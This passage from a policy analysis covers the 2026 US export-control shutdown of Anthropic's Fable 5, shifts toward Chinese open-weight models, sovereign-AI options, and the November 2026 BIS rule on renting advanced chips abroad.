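David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both sides had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to the controls only when that failed. The need for speed is a real argument for the letter, because a model that helps attackers can do harm within hours and an ordinary regulation takes months.

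Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what worried the government. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and judged both extraordinarily strong.

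Neither account is neutral, because Anthropic had its most important product at stake and officials were defending a decision they had already made. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

The two sides were closer on whether the government should be able to block dangerous models. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that it should, if outside testing shows a model to be too dangerous. Anthropic objected that this power should come from a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

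Some observers suspected that the export directive was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Its later request to OpenAI weakens the theory that it cared only about Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

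Outside lawyers mostly doubted the legal basis, to varying degrees. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, found the authority plausible on its face but thought it unclear how it applied to remote use. The Harvard essay says it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with Fable 5 as a release. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have meant to restrict only dangerous hacking abilities, in which case most AI companies have less to fear. It adds that BIS could publish technical criteria under an existing temporary control category, so that developers would know which models were likely to cause concern.

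The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI do the safety reviews and that BIS act only on CAISI's written findings. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. These rules would have forced officials to explain their decision in June. The 30-day limit would not have restored access to Fable 5 any sooner, though, because Lutnick lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

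### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick said publicly that the controls were lifted because two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay with approved American organisations.

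According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. But at the end of June the company was still working with the government on when foreign partners could use Mythos 5. A private understanding had replaced the licence, and it is harder for a foreign customer to challenge because there is no order to take to court.

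Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to set aside computing power for government research and to share what it learns about misuse. It also tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which made them block more harmless requests.

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the government sends another letter, a company that knows its users' nationalities could cut off only foreigners and keep serving Americans, instead of shutting a model down for everyone. The government would then face far less pressure at home to back down.

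### The review process since August

The executive order of 2 June sets out how a release should work for a developer that takes part:

1. The developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. The government can examine a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to get early access, mainly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks.
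4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long they can have it to themselves, so the public may wait longer than a month.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline and presented it to selected companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the text, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open-weight models.

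The framework also leaves out Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open models from China's Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The government can therefore delay a closed American model while people abroad can still download an open Chinese one.

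How voluntary the process is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Under the executive order, officials cannot use the review provisions to create a mandatory licence. But the order leaves all the departments' other legal powers intact, including the one Lutnick used ten days after Trump signed the order. At the July hearing, Kessler pointed out that BIS can restrict a model by other means if its developer skips the review, S&P Global reported. A developer with a valuable model would therefore take a large risk by declining. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still warns of gaps if a major developer stays out, or if 30 days is too short to find a model's dangers.

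In late September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed further voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments focus on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### What foreign users can expect

By December 2026 the general rule was that foreigners could use American models without a licence once a company had released them to the public. The rules are uncertain for models that have not yet been released and for those, such as Mythos 5, that companies do not offer to the public.

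There is no published trusted-partner scheme for allies. Governments discussed one around the G7 summit in France in June, according to Chatham House, but the discussions do not seem to have produced public terms. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the trusted partners in the American framework included any foreign governments. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

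In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the directive took that access away within days. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would get it back. Anthropic said only that it was still working with the US government on access for international partners.

Nothing the US government has made public treats Gulf users better or worse than Europeans. The June letter made no distinction between countries, so it applied equally to a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in Abu Dhabi. The favourable status that the UAE received in July would not have exempted the Abu Dhabi bank. The Emirati company G42 can buy American chips without a licence but has no guarantee that it can run the best American models on them.

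The Gulf is more exposed to US export controls than Europe in one respect. A customer in Paris who uses a model running in Virginia receives only answers, and the US government has to stretch the meaning of "export" to control that. If the same model runs in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the developer has to send a copy of the weights there, which is much closer to an ordinary export.

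## After June 2026: governments and customers look for substitutes

For 19 days from 12 June 2026, the public could not use Anthropic's best model. Because the shutdown was sudden, researchers can treat it as something like a natural experiment and compare what people did before and after it. If restrictions send customers abroad, some should have switched to foreign models that month.

The episode has serious flaws as an experiment. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the cutoff, and Anthropic's older models kept running. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the episode, reports that the research firm Forrester thought the direct losses were limited because few companies had built the model into their work. Americans would have been a good comparison group, but Anthropic had to cut them off too. Within days, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a strong, cheap model,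 so a shift toward Chinese models could have been caused by the cutoff or by that release.

### What governments said and did

Two days after the directive, the European Commission said that it was studying the effects on European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The next day Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", almost exactly what she had said about the Diffusion Rule 17 months earlier. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also wanted the EU to move quickly on measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

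The Gulf governments seem to have said little in public. The UAE had good reason to keep quiet, since it was about to receive favourable status for American chips.

In late June, the EU took its most concrete step of the month and moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) explains that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get even an informal promise.

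Reiners thinks Europeans have exaggerated the danger. In Reiners's view, officials reacted hastily to a supposed security flaw with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without damaging its own most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software suffers the same harm even if Washington was targeting somebody else. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

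The large sums that governments have committed to AI of their own mostly predate the directive.

| Measure | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's InvestAI programme, including four or five very large computing centres | €200 billion target | Announced February 2025 |
| An AI campus in France with Emirati money | €30–50 billion | Agreed February 2025 |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs domestic firms | £500 million | Began investing April 2026 |
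| Britain's AI hardware plan, including a national supercomputer for 2030 | £1.1 billion | Published June 2026 |

Britain published its hardware plan in the same month as the directive, but officials could hardly have costed a supercomputer in response so quickly. MGX's growing investment in Mistral's Paris data centre continues the Emirati agreement of February 2025. Austria's bid to attract AI companies would lead to relocation if a company accepted, but so far it is only an offer.

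Much of the spending on "sovereign" AI also goes to American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of such projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. The EU's five planned centres would hold about 100,000 imported processors each, fewer in total than the roughly 550,000 at Elon Musk's Colossus 2 site.

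None of these measures is a law passed because of the shutdown. Advice on contracts includes a recommendation by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that companies check for export-control risks before they buy AI services. The number of companies that have changed a contract is unknown.

### Models advertised as free of export controls

Developers reacted faster than governments. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and promoted it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that these releases and marketing claims were not a coincidence.

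Developers certainly adapted their marketing to the directive, but they can't have built the models in response to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2 to the day after the shutdown, while *Quantitative Analysis* puts its release on 16 and 17 June in its daily figures. Either way, Z.ai must have trained it before anyone knew that Fable 5 would go offline. The UAE's K2 Think had also used Qwen the year before. Fugu's independence is open to question as well, because it relies on a small model that coordinates other models. A customer would need to know which ones they are and who controls them.

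Some of the advice to leave closed American models came from the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

### Usage before and after the shutdown

The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. They present this as a sign that denying technology to rivals has backfired.

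The June directive cannot explain the 61%, because Aigazine, a minor news site, reported the same figure from data that ran only to early 2026. CodeSOTA (2026) found a similar rise among the nine largest developers on the platform. Yicai Global (*Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*) and Chu (2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*) give weekly counts for later months.

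| Period | Chinese models' share of tokens | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15% | CodeSOTA, nine largest developers |
| Mid-April 2026 | 52% | CodeSOTA, nine largest developers |
| 2–8 June | 67% | *Quantitative Analysis*, Chinese developers it lists |
| 9–15 June (shutdown begins on the 12th) | 68% | Same |
| 16–22 June | 67% | Same |
| 23–29 June | 66% | Same |
| 7–13 September | At least 48% | Yicai Global, leading models only |
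| 5–11 October | At least 50% | Chu, leading models only |
| 16–22 November | At least 53% | Yicai Global, leading models only |

The share appears to drop between June and September because the coverage changed. The autumn counts seem to include Chinese models only if they ranked near the top, so the true share was higher.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) allows a better estimate for November. Open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. Ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that seven Chinese developers supplied 87% of open-weight tokens over the last eight weeks. Multiplying the two gives a Chinese share of 68%, about the same as in June. The comparison is rough because the June data may leave out some smaller developers, but it suggests that the shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter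 was complete or nearly complete before the shutdown.

Yicai Global counted the week of 7 September as the 20th in a row in which Chinese models led American ones. The run therefore began in the same period, in late April, when DeepSeek released its cheap V4 Flash model.

### Did GLM take Anthropic's customers?

*Quantitative Analysis* argues that Anthropic lost customers because of the shutdown. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the shutdown to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that Z.ai's GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

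The post's numbers don't show that. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's weekly tokens fell only from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion, a loss of 0.32 trillion. GLM gained about 2.1 trillion. Even if GLM had picked up every token Anthropic lost, those tokens would explain only 15% of its growth. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost about 0.9 trillion tokens in the same two weeks, nearly three times as many as Anthropic.

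A fairer test compares Anthropic's actual usage with what it would have been without the shutdown. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of the growing market, it would have processed about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week of June than it did. That is less than half of GLM's gain, even if the directive caused the whole shortfall. Customers might have tried a good new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price anyway.

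Successful model releases have moved more business than the shutdown did. Anthropic's share among the American developers in the June data fell by about four percentage points over those two weeks. In November, after Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its share among the four main closed American developers rose from 19% to 34% in two weeks, according to ifanr. Chinese models went from 3% to 13% of the world market within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when Washington had not restricted access to any American model. *Quantitative Analysis* itself cites these RAND figures, which Reuters reported.

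It is also hard to attribute what happened in July to the directive, because Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage cap, stricter safeguards that sent some coding work to an older model, and a plan to charge separately for use. Willison (2026) quotes the payments company Ramp's billing data from 70,000 companies, in which Fable 5 made up 8% of July spending on Anthropic's models, and thinks the price kept that share low. Restricting a product with so small a share could shift only a small part of Anthropic's business, at least in the short run.

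### Tokens, money and location

OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". Its customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, so they are more likely than most to try a new one. Its figures also count tokens, which exaggerates the importance of cheap models. Ifanr gives average prices of about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5. In October and November the DeepSeek model handled 33% of the tokens that customers used to write software. Opus 5.5 handled 3.5% of them but accounted for 27% of the spending.

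Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform as a whole, but the shift does harm American companies. Anthropic's share of coding spending fell from 76% in January to 39% in November, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together reached 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. Customers have moved their spending as well as their token use. But this took place over most of a year in which Chinese models became much better, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July.

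Other data also show a broad trend towards open-weight models. On a similar service run by the American company Vercel, they processed 56% of all tokens in August, their first majority, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). On OpenRouter, American companies began using Chinese models more than American ones in March. The Chinese models' share of these companies' tokens reached 63% in the first week of July and then fell to 58%, 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports. The peak came in the week that Fable 5 returned and might be a small effect of the shutdown, but one week is not enough to tell.

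Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a September survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies, which 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) summarises. Companies' spending on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose within a year from 50% to 69% of their AI spending, reaching $122.7 billion. Chinese developers' models accounted for 89% of the much smaller amount spent on open-weight models. American closed models and Chinese open ones were thus both growing quickly, and the suppliers that lost share were mostly others, including Meta, whose Llama once led the open-weight market.

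None of these sources shows how customers in Europe or the Gulf behaved, although they were the foreigners the directive was meant to exclude. Switching to a Chinese model also doesn't necessarily move computing abroad. If a start-up in California replaces Claude with Kimi on a server in Virginia, Anthropic loses a customer, but the computing stays in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-ups backed by the American investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half ran most of their work on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or with American hosting companies.

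### What a country without a frontier developer can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski rule out training frontier models as a realistic form of "sovereign AI" outside the United States and China. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, and they expect a single training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027. A country could match an older model more cheaply, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, but frontier models would have improved further by the time it finished.

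They recommend cheaper forms of control:

| What the state would have | Approximate cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off a model |
| Authority over its own data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners see sensitive data |
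| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Developers neglect small markets |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use what it buys |

Under their strategy, governments would negotiate guarantees of access, share computing centres with their neighbours and keep up ordinary computer security, which still stops most attacks. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model ready on servers in their own country. They would store the weights themselves and practise switching to it. If Washington repeated the June directive, they would still have a model, though a worse one.

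Running a model domestically looks affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster, 64 chips would cost about $2–3 million. A whole government would need many such installations, but the total cost would still fit their estimate.

Guarantees of access are the weakest layer of protection. The EU asked for one in June and didn't get it, even though it had more to offer than most countries. A guarantee might not have reassured Europeans for long anyway, since they built Galileo partly because they doubted their access to GPS. Published criteria and a notice period would still help, because a company with 30 days' warning can move its work in an orderly way.

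Using suppliers from different producing countries means buying from both the United States and China, because they are the only two. The EU now calls China a "systemic rival" and is trying to buy less of its technology. Running a Chinese open-weight model on European servers avoids sending data to China, but someone in Europe must still be able to check how the model behaves. Funding for testing and staff is therefore more important than its modest share of the budget suggests.

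### How far behind are open models?

The value of an open-weight fallback depends on how much worse it is than the model it replaces. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On 1 September the best open-weight model was five points behind the best closed one. The average gap has been eight points, or about four months of progress.

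Mozilla also used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle. It gives human experts a set of tasks, times them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla put the open models' lag at about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so:

closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When closed models can handle work that takes a person 12 hours, the best open ones manage about seven. For a company whose tasks take an hour or two, the difference may hardly matter. (The September gap is probably out of date, because the big American developers have released stronger closed models since.)

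The gap is much wider in hacking, the ability that led Washington to restrict Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. On 41 known flaws in a web browser's code engine, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of that ability. But a security agency that lost a specially approved model such as Mythos 5 would find K3 a poor replacement.

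### Could the open-weight fallback disappear too?

China decides whether its developers can keep publishing their best models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access Lutnick's June letter restricted.

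The draft exempts anything already public and would create a simpler licensing process for new open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft does not threaten the models that foreigners have already downloaded, and Beijing has good reasons to let its developers keep publishing, since open releases win users abroad and put pressure on American prices. But even a simple licence lets officials refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that an attack on Chinese interests by someone using a Chinese model could lead them to do so.

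Washington could also limit access to substitutes. In July 2026, reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models led to protests from an association of start-ups and, separately, from a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the second group's statement as first published, and were lobbying for restrictions. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban and decided against one. Even a ban covering only American users would have affected many foreign companies, because they run their software with American hosting firms, which would have had to stop offering the models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want organisations to hold the weights and the hardware to run them, not just an account with a host.

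Stored weights do not improve, though. Suppose China stopped publishing models and nobody else filled the gap, while closed models kept improving at the rate Mozilla measured. After a year, the length of task closed models could handle would have grown by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 5.5), or about 4.5. They started 1.74 times ahead, so they could then handle tasks about eight times as long as the stored model could. The stored model would still sort security logs and review simple code as well as before, but it would be much less useful against attackers who had found a way to use the newer closed models.

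## November 2026: rented computing power and the limits of American reach

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Wall Street Journal described one such deal in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and the Chinese developer INF Tech was going to use them remotely. The buyer was Indonesian and the chips stayed in Indonesia, so the usual licence for Chinese buyers did not apply.

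The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for deals like this one. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must follow it even though the public can still comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

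### What needs a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. BIS will review applications case by case. The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt.

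The rule treats the chips, rather than the computing power, as the export. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not subject to export controls, and the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule only narrows that position. This approach has a stronger legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, which treated the use of a model as an export. Still, BIS issued the rule before the Senate had voted on a House-passed bill to authorise controls on remote access.

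Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the rule hard to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** Data centres that share work and copy data between them as a single system count as one. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two such buildings.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after buying its chips, it needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.
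- **No de minimis exemption.** Putting an American chip in a foreign-made server does not free it from the rule, however small its share of the server's value.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

The provision on later changes works because US regulations count a new use or user inside a foreign country as a "transfer", which can need a licence even if the chip never moves. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. An operator that thought it was selling an unregulated service may not accept that it was breaking the law.

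### Twelve million TPP in chips

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach the threshold much sooner.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks are over the limit. The 2,300 chips in Jakarta would be about seven times the limit.

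The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.7 times the threshold, using 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100. The rule therefore also covers much smaller projects, including services that only run existing models.

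A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for answering users' questions. If one operator has ten small Chinese customers, it is less clear whether their use counts together, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies".

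### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The rule covers data centres "wherever located", including those in the Gulf. It does not single out the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but earlier rules have left the two countries in different positions.

In the UAE, G42, its cloud company and eight American companies have been able to import chips without a licence since July 2026. That exemption did not cover end-use controls such as the new requirement. G42 can still import large numbers of GB300s without a licence, but it needs US permission to rent more than about 200 of them to a Chinese company. The requirement closes much of the gap that Just Security identified in the July rule, but it does not apply to smaller rentals.

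Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4, and Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restores the earlier chip licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Saudi company Humain therefore needs a licence to import chips and could need another to rent them to Chinese companies. Renting out 0.6% of the 35,000 GB300s it can already buy would reach the threshold.

The rule gives American companies no general exemption from the data-centre requirement. Microsoft would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company, just as G42 would.

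### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The second main requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which Stan says include monthly reports.

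A Malaysian operator must now wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same town does not. The Diffusion Rule would have given large American cloud companies a similar advantage. The exemption is also oddly generous next to the rules for the Gulf. An American company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence but needs one to send them to its data centre in Saudi Arabia.

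BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule in the same document, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. The removal ended the worldwide licence requirement and deleted control-list entry 4E091, which covered model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and one of its exceptions, for chip manufacturing. The United States can therefore still claim control over an advanced chip made in Taiwan wherever it is going, although exports to most destinations no longer need a licence.

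BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make and package advanced chips. These factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show that it is not. Designers in countries that need a chip licence now have fewer ways to show this. The change could affect a Malaysian company that designs its own AI chip as well as one that wants to buy Nvidia's.

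### First effects in Southeast Asia

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. It was unclear whether the halt was a pause to sort out the paperwork or would last longer.

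The reported halt went further than the rule, which lets BIS approve sales and exempts American companies. An earlier New York Fed study found that American suppliers had likewise dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. Nvidia also had reason to be careful, because American officials were already investigating one of its largest customers in Singapore. A halt of a few days does not show that Southeast Asia has lost its data-centre business or that local operators have found another supplier. Singapore's government was still reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

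### Approved sales to China

On the day the rule took effect, Congress published records showing that BIS had approved large chip sales to Chinese companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) says the applications covered six months from December 2025.

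EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for some of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
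| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These add up to 572,000, so other buyers account for roughly 308,000 more.

The records mark the sales "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) says it is unclear how many chips arrived. The figures show what American officials were willing to allow, but not how much computing power China gained.

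The approvals cover 879,868 chips, of models such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which have at least the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. If all of them only matched the H100, their combined TPP would still be more than 1,100 times the licensing threshold for rentals. A data centre in Jakarta now needs a licence to rent 800 chips to Tencent, which had permission to buy 150,000.

The policy is less contradictory than that comparison suggests. BIS reviews sales to China case by case only for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000, and the GB300s that a Chinese company could rent abroad have nearly three times that. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also caps direct shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users.

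Even so, the two sets of rules are inconsistent. BIS presumes it will deny a Chinese company a licence to import GB300s, but will consider case by case whether the company can rent the same chips in Malaysia. The committee also objected that some approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. All four buyers it highlighted are on the list, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), though Inquisitr notes that some were added only after BIS had cleared their licences.

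### Who is the customer?

The rule depends on what the exporter or data-centre operator knows. Under US regulations, "knowledge" includes having good reason to know, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS expects chip exporters and the operators of data centres and foreign factories to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control.

The threshold makes it easier to identify the customers. Renting 760 H100s at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million a year. An operator normally finds out who is behind a contract of that size, at least to make sure it gets paid. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of ordinary users in June, but a data centre may have only a few customers this large.

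A customer that resells computing power or hides its owner is the harder problem. Megaspeed, which rents out Nvidia chips, is an example. Stan calls it a Singapore company, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese. Megaspeed would have come under the licence requirement from 2023 if it had a Chinese parent, but could have bought the chips freely if it was an independent Singapore company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. American officials were still investigating after these deals.

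On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left room for doubt about this. But the guidance helps only when someone has identified the parent company. Even TSMC, which had more expertise and more to lose than most data-centre operators, made parts for Huawei's chips without knowing who the real customer was. The House committee also says that Nvidia asked for permission to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in its sales to China.

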